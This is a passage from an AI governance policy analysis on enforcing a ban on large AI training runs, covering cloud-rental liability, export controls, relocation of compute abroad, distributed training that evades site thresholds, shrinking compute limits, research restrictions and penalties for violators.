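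Mining also pays from the first day. At mid-2026 prices, the machines in China earned about $3.7 million a day, in a currency their owners can sell without explaining where it came from. A secret training run costs money for months, and the owner can earn it back only by letting people use the model, which could attract attention. This should discourage companies much more than a government or a group that wants the model for itself.

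Running a finished model (inference) resembles mining more than training does, because many copies can work separately, each needs only a modest internet connection, and customers pay as they go. A ban that also covered inference would probably leave a scattered black market like China's, even if it ended large training runs.

Enforcement also depends on the supply of new equipment. China outlawed mining, but its manufacturers kept making the machines for export, and brokers could apparently still supply illegal mines four years later. A treaty that tracked AI chips from the factory would gradually deprive hidden sites of replacements. Export controls alone don't achieve this, as the smuggling of AI chips into China shows.

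In other ways, training is harder to police than mining. Most Bitcoin mining machines can do nothing else, so an inspector who finds a rack of them needs no further proof, whereas AI chips have many innocent uses. A secret cluster can train a model without contacting anyone, so investigators would have nothing like a mining pool to trace it through. Bitcoin's software also gives everyone a running total of all mining. Nothing similar exists for AI, so a government that had missed a fifth of the chips might never find out.

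The machines that escape closure also have different effects under the two bans. A mine's electricity use is proportional to its size, so closing 80% of mining capacity ends about 80% of the power use. With training, the danger depends mostly on how many chips can work together. If a thousand hidden sites had 16 H100s each and could not cooperate, each site would take two years to complete a run of 10^24 operations, but the same 16,000 chips in one building could do it in less than 18 hours.

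## How does cloud computing complicate enforcement?

AI developers often rent their chips, whereas the owner of a cryptocurrency mine usually buys the machines, runs them and keeps the coins. A cloud provider, a company that lets customers use its computers over the internet, can rent a developer thousands of AI chips for a week, and the developer never needs to know which building they are in. Renting makes it harder to decide who has broken a ban and which government can punish them. But it also means that a company other than the developer keeps records and can cut off access to the chips.

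### Who is responsible for a rented training run?

Renting can divide one site among four parties. One company owns the building and supplies power and cooling. Another, such as a leasing company, owns the chips. The cloud provider runs the machines and sells time on them, and the customer decides what to run. A very large provider may own the buildings and chips too, but smaller ones often rent both.

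Suppose that a worldwide ban forbids training runs above 10^24 operations, as the MIRI draft does. A German start-up rents 2,000 H100s from a provider in Singapore. The chips belong to a Japanese leasing company and sit in a building in Malaysia. On the assumptions of Scher and colleagues, the start-up could pass the limit in six days. A law might divide the blame like this:

| Party | What it controls | What it normally sees | What it could be liable for |
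|---|---|---|---|
| Building owner (Malaysia) | Power, cooling and doors | Electricity use and visitors | Housing chips that nobody has declared |
| Chip owner (Japan) | Legal title to the chips | Lease payments and a delivery address | Failing to register the chips or check who leases them |
| Cloud provider (Singapore) | Accounts and the network | The customer's name, chip-hours and data traffic | Allowing the run, or failing to make the required checks |
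| Customer (Germany) | Code, data and the finished model | Everything about the run | Ordering the run |

Suppose a German company orders a forbidden training run from a Singaporean provider whose chips are in a Malaysian data hall. The company is the main offender, but Malaysian police can't make arrests in Germany, and Germany could prosecute only if its law covered runs that German companies order abroad. Singapore could demand the provider's records, which are the best evidence. Malaysia could make the building owner cut the power, but that would also cut off every other customer in the hall. A treaty would therefore need to require each member to punish its own companies for forbidden runs anywhere, and to answer requests for records within a day or two, because this run would take less than a week.

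American export law already has to deal with this division, because it applies to a chip for as long as the chip exists. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in the National Law Review that companies that only house their tenants' servers could be liable for restricted chips or customers that a tenant, or a tenant's own tenant, brings in. These companies may have assumed that the law didn't concern them.

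The rule on remote access that took effect in November 2026 also applies to anyone who holds the chips or is responsible for them. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), this includes a data center operator that had no part in importing them. If the German start-up's parent company were in Shanghai, the start-up's 2,000 chips would be far above the rule's limit of about 758 H100s. The data center's operator would then need an American license to serve the start-up, even though no chip had moved.

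A ban could make everyone who holds the chips responsible for them. Each party would then have a reason to check the next, and the authorities could punish whichever one they can reach. But a building owner cannot see what its tenants' machines compute, so it would be fairer to hold the owner liable only for failing to register chips or refusing an order to cut the power.

### How providers could help

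*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that cloud providers can help enforce AI rules as intermediaries between regulators and developers. It examines whether providers could verify customers' identities, keep records, classify workloads and add up how much computing each customer uses.

Much of this information is on the customer's bill. The German start-up's bill would show 288,000 chip-hours, or 2,000 chips for 144 hours. An H100 can perform at most about 7×10^18 8-bit operations an hour, so the provider could calculate that the start-up had performed no more than about 2×10^24 operations. Without reading any code, the provider could flag every customer with enough chip-hours to exceed the legal limit. Many of those customers would only be running finished models, and the provider or an inspector would still have to distinguish them from customers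 who were training models.

A provider can also stop a run within minutes by suspending one account, which leaves other customers' machines on and is much easier than closing the building.

The cloud market is concentrated enough for this to cover a lot of computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest general-purpose clouds. Epoch AI has traced 78% of frontier AI chips to named owners, but that figure is only a rough guide to the rental market because it includes companies that buy chips for their own use.

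American export policy may concentrate the market further. The November rule requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts recipients headquartered in the United States if the supplier reports each month. According to the National Law Review, the reports must include the parties and their parent companies, the destination, and the number and performance of the chips. The reports would give officials a partial register of American companies' chips abroad.

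Relying on big providers weakens competition. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, complained that an earlier American rule, which the government never enforced, gave Microsoft, Google and Amazon a large advantage over foreign rivals. They called this regulatory capture. A ban that let only a few approved companies rent out chips would be easier to enforce, but it would protect those companies from competitors.

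### What providers can miss

Renting weakens one reason for MIRI's 16-chip limit, that very few individuals own that many chips. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, a customer could rent 16 for a week for about $7,000 and reach 10^22 operations, the threshold for advance approval. Renting 2,000 chips for the German start-up's run would cost $720,000, while buying them would cost about $62 million at 2025 prices. Providers would therefore have to check many more people than could afford to buy a cluster.

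Those people could open several accounts under different names. This works poorly at a single provider, because chips training a model together would have to communicate over the provider's own network. Heavy traffic between accounts that supposedly belong to strangers would be an obvious warning sign.

Accounts with different providers are harder to connect. A customer could train a model in stages, moving the saved copy from one company to the next, so that no provider saw the total computing used. Only an authority that collected reports from all of them could add it up. The American rule partly addresses this by counting "linked data centers" together, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources and workloads over a network. But a Chinese company could apparently rent 750 H100s from each of ten unlinked data centers without passing the limit.

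Resellers can keep the actual users of chips out of a provider's records. A provider may know that it rents 2,000 chips to a company in Dubai but not that the company rents them to someone else. The American rule therefore covers indirect access too. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a license is also required when a customer uses the chips to train models for a company in a listed country, such as China.

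To enforce this, the rule requires chip sellers to find out who their customers' customers are. They must ask foreign data centers for their customer checks, which must cover who owns or controls each customer. If a data center won't or can't answer, the seller must presume that a violation is likely unless it can resolve the doubt, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). This gives honest data centers a good reason to keep records, but it is less effective against a reseller that supplies convincing false ones, especially after the chips are delivered, when the seller has little left to withhold.

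Encryption limits what a provider can see. Some chips offer confidential computing, which protects a customer's code and data even from the company that runs the machine. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want that protection. Patel and colleagues thought the abandoned rule would have made confidential computing effectively illegal on very large clusters, because providers would have had to know whether customers were training frontier models for China.

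Even when a customer's work is encrypted, a cloud provider can count the chips and hours used and measure the network traffic, which is enough to calculate the largest training run the customer could have completed. It can't easily tell whether the customer was training a model. Baker and colleagues think confidential computing could eventually help with this too, if the chips kept trustworthy records of their work that inspectors could check without seeing the customer's secrets. But they say this poses unsolved technical problems, and governments might have to replace chips that aren't secure enough.

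Small GPU-rental firms, often called neoclouds, are a weaker point in enforcement than the large clouds. A firm with 100 servers has 800 H100s, enough to complete a run of 10^24 operations in about 15 days. Amazon can lose any one customer with little effect on its business, but a small firm may depend on a single contract and so have very little reason to report that customer.

According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Nvidia has announced that neoclouds outside the United States must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where chips are for government audits. That would help officials find these small firms' chips. It wouldn't show who is using them, though, because customers can use a chip remotely without moving it.

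### Chinese companies that rent abroad

American controls on chip exports restrict hardware but are unclear about renting it. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, obtained the use of about 2,300 banned Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation described in Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*. The deal covered 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 system and was worth up to $100 million. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer.

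Based on the National Law Review's estimate for one such rack, the 32 racks had a combined score of about 83 million TPP, or 5,200 H100-equivalents. That is almost seven times the limit in the new American rule. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, these chips could complete a run of 10^24 operations in just over two days.

Telepolis.pl also mentions allegations that two larger Chinese companies, Alibaba and ByteDance, trained their Qwen and Doubao language models on Nvidia chips in rented data centers in Southeast Asia. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports a similar American allegation about the AI company Moonshot.

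Much of this renting appeared to be legal at the time. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity wasn't subject to its rules, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user. It now says some of these arrangements have been illegal since 2023. Its rules already restricted exports of advanced chips "for an entity" based in China. According to Holland & Knight, BIS reads those words to include sales to a data center that gives more than half of its computing capacity to such an entity. The Indonesian deal could therefore have been illegal if INF Tech used most of the data center's capacity. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deals contestable.

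Under the rule, data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". That is a strong threat to a company that needs new chips every few years. However, the National Law Review points out that the rule doesn't cover data centers inside the United States, since chips installed there haven't been exported.

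Nvidia has also told customers that it won't sell to anyone who rents more than 50% of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. On its own, this limit would be very loose, because a provider with 20,000 H100s could rent 9,000 of them to Chinese companies and remain a customer.

It is unclear whether BIS has the authority to regulate renting. The Remote Access Security Act would expressly allow it to do so, including by issuing licenses and imposing penalties. The House of Representatives passed the act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, and it will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. WilmerHale notes that BIS supported the act, apparently because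 it thought it needed the new power. A company challenging the November rule in court could cite that support as evidence that BIS lacked the authority to issue it.

Congress may settle the question another way. In early December, its leaders agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defense bill, Eastland reports. The act includes provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in foreign data centers. Neither bill had passed by then, although Congress has passed a defense bill every year for decades.

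Rules for checking customers inside the United States are further behind. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of every foreign customer. Providers would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could be useful for cyberattacks. A year later, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. In June 2026, two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would allow providers to report suspected misuse but not require them to, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). They would have had little reason to propose voluntary reporting if a mandatory system were already working.

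A ban would need to go further than any of these measures. They are meant to identify customers connected to particular countries, so a provider can clear most of its customers by checking who owns them. Under a ban on large training runs, an American or German customer would be as much of a concern as a Chinese one, and the provider would have to check what every large customer was doing.

### Would computing move to another country?

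If one country closes its data centers, owners can move the machines abroad, as cryptocurrency miners did after China banned mining. Renting computing power also lets customers move their work without moving any hardware. A developer that loses access to chips in Ohio can send its data and saved model to a data center in Malaysia and continue training there, if it can find free capacity. Distance matters little for training because nobody is waiting for an immediate answer.

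Export controls provide the best evidence that demand for AI computing moves between countries. As the United States restricted chip sales to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of the most advanced chips, according to the National Law Review. Patel and colleagues, who track individual sites, found about three gigawatts of data center capacity under construction in Malaysia in early 2025, as much as Meta had used worldwide to serve all its traffic a year earlier. Some of the imported chips served local or Western customers, and smugglers may have sent others on to China, so these figures don't directly measure how much computing Chinese customers rented.

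The evidence from data center moratoriums is much weaker. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and resumed approvals with strict limits in 2022. Developers built heavily in the neighboring Malaysian state of Johor, but Johor also had cheaper land, and new Chinese demand arrived at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the growth the moratorium caused.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the American moratoriums of 2026 have moved projects elsewhere. The moratoriums are too recent to have affected where finished data centers are located. Counting canceled projects wouldn't answer the question either, because developers often consider several places for the same data center. Most of these moratoriums cover a single state or town, so a developer can usually move a project without leaving the country.

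A national closure would displace far more computing than other countries could quickly absorb. By the rough estimate used above for compensation, American AI chips draw about 18 gigawatts, including cooling. Malaysia's three gigawatts, which count only the computers, would be enough for about a fifth of those chips. The rest would have to wait for new buildings and power plants. Relocation could therefore undermine a closure over several years, but probably not in the first few months.

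Host countries could also refuse the business. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centers there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The US Bureau of Industry and Security adds pressure in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) by threatening countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on chips.

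Sanders's bill, S. 4214, would ban exports of AI hardware to countries without "comparable" laws, to keep data centers from moving abroad. If the ban worked, new American chips couldn't go to data centers in Malaysia instead of Virginia.

A foreign country doesn't need a moratorium of its own to qualify for American hardware. Its laws have to resemble those that would allow the American moratorium to end, such as a requirement that AI products be approved before release. A country that passed such laws could import American chips and build as many data centers as it liked while construction in the United States remained frozen, so it would be a very attractive place to build them. A country without these laws would lose access to American hardware even if it froze all construction.

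The bill also doesn't mention rented access. An American company that couldn't expand at home could rent chips that were already abroad, or foreign-made chips that American law doesn't cover. The U.S. Senate bill does forbid "in-country transfers", which in American export law include a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country. That rule would probably stop a foreign data center from converting ordinary servers to large-scale AI. It is much less clear whether a new remote customer at an existing AI data center counts as a new user. Congress could avoid that dispute by naming rented computing in the bill, as the Remote Access Security Act does.

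## Could training continue at sites too small to be covered?

A developer that loses its data center might rent chips abroad or split a training run among many small sites at home. Every proposed limit exempts some sites, such as halls just under 20 megawatts or clusters of 16 H100s. Exempting them is safe only if they can't combine their work efficiently and can't achieve much alone. Both conditions are weakening because researchers have developed training methods that need much less communication between sites, and they keep finding algorithms that reach the same ability with less computation.

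### Why training normally happens in one place

Suppose ten sites train one model together in the ordinary way. Each site holds a full copy of the model. At every step, each site works through its own share of the training text and calculates gradients, which show how to adjust the model. The sites then exchange and average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, so the ten copies stay identical. No site can start the next step until the exchange ends.

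Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long it would take to exchange gradients for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) over home internet connections that upload 60 megabits a second. At 32 bits per number, one set of gradients takes up about 21 trillion bits. Sending one set and receiving another would take around eight days. Training DeepSeek-V3 took roughly 235,000 steps, so the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years.

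In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), in which each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites average their changes. Exchanging data once every 500 steps would cut the 5,000 years to about ten. Rounding each number to 4 bits would cut that to about 15 months, and a faster connection would shorten it in proportion. Later versions also send the data in pieces while the chips continue computing.

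### What the model loses

Copies of a model that train separately learn somewhat different things, and averaging them can undo some of the progress. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) compares training to walking downhill. If two copies descend parallel valleys, their average may lie on the hill between them.

Training becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. In the experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one site to eight was like losing a third of the computation. If each further eightfold increase wasted the same fraction, a run on 10,000 sites would need six times as many operations as a run in one data center. Nobody has tested the method on close to that many sites.

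Rounding the numbers also makes each exchange less accurate, but a site can store the rounding error and add it to a later exchange, which recovers most of the lost accuracy.

Limited memory is harder to work around. Each site needs room for a full copy of the model, so small sites have to train a small model. Any given amount of computation has a best balance between the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from. Developers often use a somewhat smaller model and more text than that, because small models are cheaper to run, but far beyond that balance a model improves very slowly. Developers can instead split a larger model across several sites, but the sites then have to exchange intermediate results constantly, and compressing those results lowers the quality of the model.

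### The largest runs so far

Several start-ups have trained models over the internet to show that it can work:

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 6×10^22 |
| Protocol Model 8B | Pluralis Research | 8 billion | 6×10^22 to 6×10^23 |
| Consilience | Nous Research | 40 billion | 6×10^22 to 6×10^23 |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 72.7 billion | 4.8×10^23 |

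Covenant-72B was the largest published run of this type that Rahman knew of in May 2026. It used almost half of the 10^24 operations that the MIRI draft would allow, and about a thousandth of what the largest training runs of 2025 used. Sixteen H100s could have done the same computation in about a year. The run is important because the slow connections hurt it so little. The developers compressed the exchanged data 146-fold, and the chips spent 94.5% of their time computing. The finished model matched Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, despite training on much less text.

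INTELLECT-1 also scored about the same on Epoch AI's index of model ability as a conventional model from the same period that had used a similar number of operations. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, note that the early models trained over the internet did worse than others of the same size. Both comparisons can be right, because a conventional 10-billion-parameter model typically trains on more text and so uses more computation.

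Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites, since most of the chips only generate attempts at solving problems. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The MIRI draft separately caps further training of existing models at 10^23 operations, which 16 H100s could perform in 73 days. An uninspected cluster could plausibly exceed that cap on its own.

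### Can volunteers catch up with the leading companies?

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argued that the internet was too slow and unreliable for frontier training, but that several small data centers might be able to work together. Epoch AI, which reviewed more than 100 papers on decentralized training, thinks frontier-scale training over the internet is probably feasible, but doubts that independent developers can gather enough chips to do it this decade.

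The largest training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. But the largest active network that Epoch AI found in late 2025 had about 1/300 of the computing speed of a frontier data center. That network was Templar, which was used to train Covenant-72B.

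Epoch AI estimates how large these networks could become by looking at earlier projects that combined many people's computers. Folding@home, which uses volunteers' computers to simulate proteins for medical research, was at one point fast enough to perform 2×10^25 operations in 100 days, about what developers used for the leading models of 2023. Bitcoin's machines and buildings are worth around $30 billion, enough to pay for an AI site that could train a model with 3×10^27 operations. From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that training runs over the internet could become 50 to 5,000 times larger. It expects the current growth to last three to six more years, although at 20-fold a year even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three.

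Both comparisons are much less likely to hold under a ban. Folding@home's volunteers weren't breaking any law, and Bitcoin pays its miners immediately. An open training network also has to let strangers join, so an investigator could join and look for the other members' internet addresses. Chinese officials found many small cryptocurrency mines in a similar way, through their network connections.

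Such a network could still be difficult to stop. Kryś and colleagues describe a peer-to-peer design in which the members' machines coordinate the training run themselves. If the police seized some machines, the others could reorganize and accept replacements, and there would be no company in charge to receive a closure order. As of mid-2025, no training network had become fully independent of a central organizer, although Prime Intellect had stated this as a goal.

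### What this does to a legal limit

A secret project could break a ban without matching the leading companies. Scher and Thiergart expect companies to keep large training runs in a few large data centers as long as that is legal, because it is more efficient. If governments prohibited those runs, anyone who continued would have a reason to accept the lower efficiency and spread the training across smaller sites.

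Rahman, who works at MIRI, modeled a well-funded developer that keeps every site below the MIRI draft's limit on computing capacity and connects the sites over the ordinary internet. He estimates that the developer could exceed 10^24 operations with $1.6 million of hardware, 10^25 with $31 million, and 10^26 with $3.8 billion. The smuggled server order that CNAS describes was worth $120 million, almost four times the estimate for 10^25.

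The resulting models would be worse than these totals suggest. Rahman estimates that the $3.8 billion project would produce a model no better than one that a single data center could train with about 2×10^25 operations. A developer could therefore break a low limit cheaply by dividing a run among tiny sites, but approaching the frontier this way would be very expensive.

Some of the model's assumptions favor the violator. The project has up to two years, never runs out of fresh text to train on, and loses no time to late or broken machines. Rahman says the project could reach the limits even in six months. His formulas come from experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and no more than 16 copies, and he extends them to up to 250 times as many copies. He considers it well established that such a project could pass the legal limits, but he is much less sure of the figures above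 10^26.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that governments could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training within a decade if these methods keep improving. That seems too pessimistic for the largest runs, because a developer that spreads its chips out needs more of them and has to buy them from someone. Kryś and colleagues similarly argue that export controls will remain useful. The warning is much more convincing for a limit as low as 10^24.

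American power limits are weaker still if they treat each site separately, because companies already train across several data centers linked by fast private connections. Kryś and colleagues report that OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. One site just below 20 megawatts would need almost a year to match the largest training runs of 2025. Ten such sites together could do it in less than two months, even after the loss that the experiments with eight sites suggest.

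### How the MIRI draft responds

As written, the MIRI draft's joint-workload test covers distributed training, but to apply it officials would have to prove that machines at different sites are part of the same training run.

The draft's bandwidth test doesn't help much with this. At its limit of 25 gigabits a second, exchanging data at every step would take about 13 years in total for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, but exchanging it every 500 steps would take only nine days. Rahman also rejects general caps on internet speed, because a site with hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips can easily pay for a good connection, and slowing everyone's internet would be extremely unpopular. He thinks monitoring internet traffic would work no better, because most traffic is encrypted and a training site needs no more bandwidth than an ordinary household has.

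The memory test is more useful. Rahman proposed adding it to the draft because a limit on computing speed alone favors chips with a lot of memory, which can hold a larger model at each site. He calculates that the limit of 1,280 gigabytes would reduce the largest model that fits at one uninspected site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A violator would need about five times as many sites to produce an equally good model, and a run of 10^25 operations would cost about 50% more.

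A 50% increase in cost wouldn't stop a government, but the extra sites could expose the project. If five times as many sites meant 500 informed people instead of 100, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the project in a given year, the chance of keeping it secret that year would fall from 90% to 61%. A careful organizer could tell most technicians very little, so the real effect might be smaller.

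Rahman therefore recommends rewards for informants. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would similarly reward people who report chip smuggling, and Rahman wants to extend such rewards to reports of illegal training runs. He expects this to work well against private groups but poorly against foreign governments, whose employees are harder to reach and protect.

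A registry of every AI chip is the only measure he rates as highly effective against private groups and at least moderately effective against governments. It would work best if chips also reported their location. Another option is to make chips that stop working unless the authorities renew their licenses. Current chips can't do this, and many can't be updated to do it, so a violator could use old hardware for years. Recent training methods also let developers combine different types of chip in one run, which makes the old ones more useful.

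Finding one site may reveal who runs the others, but some newer methods let a training run continue after losing several sites, so inspectors would need to enter all the suspected sites at about the same time. The MIRI draft allows 20 challenge inspections per year in any one country, unless the United States and China both agree to change the number. A host government that wanted to stop the run could search the remaining sites with its own police. If the host government were behind the run, foreign inspectors could use all their inspections for the year on a fraction of the sites.

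Baker and colleagues propose meters and network taps that can't detect undeclared chips, so they say governments must separately rule out hidden "large, decentralized collections of AI chips."

### A limit that shrinks every year

Small clusters also become more dangerous if developers learn to do more with each operation. The threefold annual improvement that Scher and colleagues cite comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who compared how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard texts. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues put the improvement at sixfold a year, and an analysis from MIRI put it at 16-fold to 60-fold.

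The table shows how far a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to give the same protection at each rate. The last column shows how soon a run of 10^24 operations, the most the MIRI draft would allow, could produce a model as capable as those from the largest runs of 2025, which used 5×10^26. Rahman, who corresponded with the people who wrote the draft, assumes the slowest rate for a world in which the treaty restricts research.

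| Improvement per year | Limit after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | 10^24 operations match the largest runs of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11 | 7 | 5 | After 15 years |
| 3-fold | 5 | 2 | 0.6 | After 6 years |
| 6-fold | 3 | 0.4 | 0.07 | After 3.5 years |
| 16-fold | 1 | 0.06 | 0.004 | After 2 years |
| 60-fold | 0.3 | 0.004 | 0.00007 | After 1.5 years |

If the limit fell sixfold a year, it would reach roughly one top gaming card within two years. Enforcing it would then mean monitoring home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and say it would be wrong even if it were.

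The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. Text prediction is a narrow test of the main stage of training. The later estimates use scores on many kinds of tasks, which also improve when developers choose better data or add reinforcement learning at the end. The MIRI analysis covers how quickly other developers can reduce the computation needed to match an ability that a leading model has shown. Catching up is easier than leading because latecomers can copy published methods and train a small model on a large model's answers.

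The highest rates are therefore relevant to how soon a small cluster could reproduce a model like those of 2025. They are a poor guide to how soon it could build a superintelligence, because there would be no superintelligence to copy. All of these rates also come from a period when companies could test ideas on enormous clusters, which researchers under a ban would not have.

However, averages can hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2. That is nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate, and the authorities would have had little warning. An approach other than deep learning might need far less hardware from the start.

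### Does computation measure danger?

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker concluded instead from the same trend that a fixed compute threshold would soon single out the wrong models. At the time, an American executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act had just set stricter duties for models above 10^25. Hooker argued that the relationship between computation and risk was uncertain and changing fast, because new small models were already outperforming much larger old ones and developers could make a model considerably more capable after its main training.

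Heim and Koessler replied to this type of criticism in a paper that year. They agreed that computation is a crude measure of risk but defended it as a first filter, because developers can estimate it before training starts and regulators can use it to pick out the few models they should test more carefully. Lawmakers have mostly sided with them. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but California adopted the same figure of 10^26 later that year in an AI transparency law, and the European limit remains in place.

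A first filter works better for reporting duties than for a ban. If a reporting rule misses a small but dangerous model, regulators can still test the model later and correct the rule. A ban is supposed to prevent anyone from training that model, so the limit has to be right before training starts.

Scher and colleagues accept much of Hooker's premise. They say their plan depends on AI continuing to need large amounts of computation, and they see early signs of change in models that improve by computing for longer before they answer. Hooker saw the unstable relationship as a reason not to rely on computation limits, but Scher and colleagues see it as a reason to restrict the research that makes it unstable.

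### Restricting the research

The MIRI draft would restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips and new ways of making them. It would also restrict work on distributed training that lets developers avoid monitored facilities. A division of the treaty's technical body would decide which projects governments must monitor and which they must forbid. Nobody could fund, teach or publish forbidden research. Any training run above 10^22 operations could use only techniques from an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of a violation.

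Each government would need an agency to advise researchers in neighboring fields and punish violators. American and Chinese officials could also interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, and perhaps a few hundred of them are critical to progress. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions more have basic technical knowledge.

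Scher and colleagues cite as their main precedent the U.S. Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about designing nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Nobody knows whether this is constitutional. In 1979, the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. American courts are very reluctant to let the government block a publication in advance, and a ban on teaching and publishing AI research would cover far more people than nuclear secrecy has.

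Scientists have sometimes accepted limits voluntarily. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed not to perform certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, but the agreement left most of their field open. The MIRI draft would end the main work of many AI researchers, so it would probably need both penalties and payments to researchers. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international center paid former weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that they wouldn't sell their skills. Governments could offer AI researchers similar work, although they would be competing with much higher salaries.

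Dangerous research would also be hard to identify. The draft permits work on specific applications, such as medicine or industrial automation, if it doesn't make AI more capable in general. But researchers often can't know in advance whether their work will do so. Researchers designed the transformer for machine translation, and a reviewer in 2017 might well have approved it as a harmless application.

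Even a clear rule would be hard to enforce against small groups. Testing a new training method may take only a few chips, and some ideas begin on paper. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice large secret projects, but they admit that a different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. AI models that can do research would make enforcement harder still, because officials could not learn what those models are working on by tracking researchers' jobs.

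The restrictions would come too late to keep distributed training methods secret, since Google and the start-ups have already published their main ones. Companies also study these methods for ordinary reasons, such as using older chips and keeping a training run going when some machines fail.

A research ban can be useful without stopping everyone. Scher and colleagues argue that most researchers want legal, respectable jobs, and that a hidden group would work more slowly without new publications or many colleagues. If the restrictions cut annual progress from threefold to 1.5-fold, it would be about 15 years, instead of about six, before a legal run of 10^24 operations could match the largest runs of 2025. The slowdown depends on nearly every country taking part. If one country with many AI researchers let them continue to publish, people everywhere could read the results and use them on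 the chips they had kept.

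## What can be done about those who refuse?

Detecting a violation achieves little unless someone can stop it. A government can fine a company that breaks the ban, jail its managers, cut off its power and take its chips. If a government breaks the ban, no higher authority can enforce it, so other governments have to persuade the violator, cut off its supplies or use force.

### Punishing companies

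A fine deters a company only if the company expects to lose more from the fine than it would gain by breaking the law. Suppose a company with $30 billion in annual revenue expects a forbidden model to add $10 billion in profit. The profit could be larger, since investors valued OpenAI alone at $500 billion in October 2025. Repeating one of the largest training runs of 2025 would cost much less than that profit, about $350 million at a rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour.

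Suppose also that the company owns 450,000 H100s, which cost it $14 billion and will last five years. Some possible penalties would compare with the expected profit as follows:

| Penalty | Cost to the company | Share of the expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine for one violation of California's AI transparency law | $1 million | 0.01% |
| 30 days without power, counting only the chips' loss of value | $230 million | 2% |
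| Maximum fine under the European Union's AI Act, 7% of worldwide revenue | $2.1 billion | 21% |
| Loss of all the chips | Up to $14 billion | Up to 140% |

If the company thought it had an even chance of escaping detection, a fine would have to exceed $20 billion to outweigh the profit. Few companies could pay that much. A start-up would go bankrupt, so raising the fine further would not deter it.

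Prison sentences put the risk on the people who make the decisions, because a chief executive can't pass a sentence on to shareholders. They also give engineers a strong reason to refuse an illegal order or report it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would set a maximum of 20 years. However, prosecutors would usually have to prove that the defendants knew the training run was illegal.

The MIRI draft leaves penalties for forbidden research to each government but requires them to be severe enough to deter it. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could also treat deliberate attempts to build a superintelligence as crimes against humanity. Many countries can prosecute such crimes wherever they take place, so a researcher who fled abroad could still face arrest.

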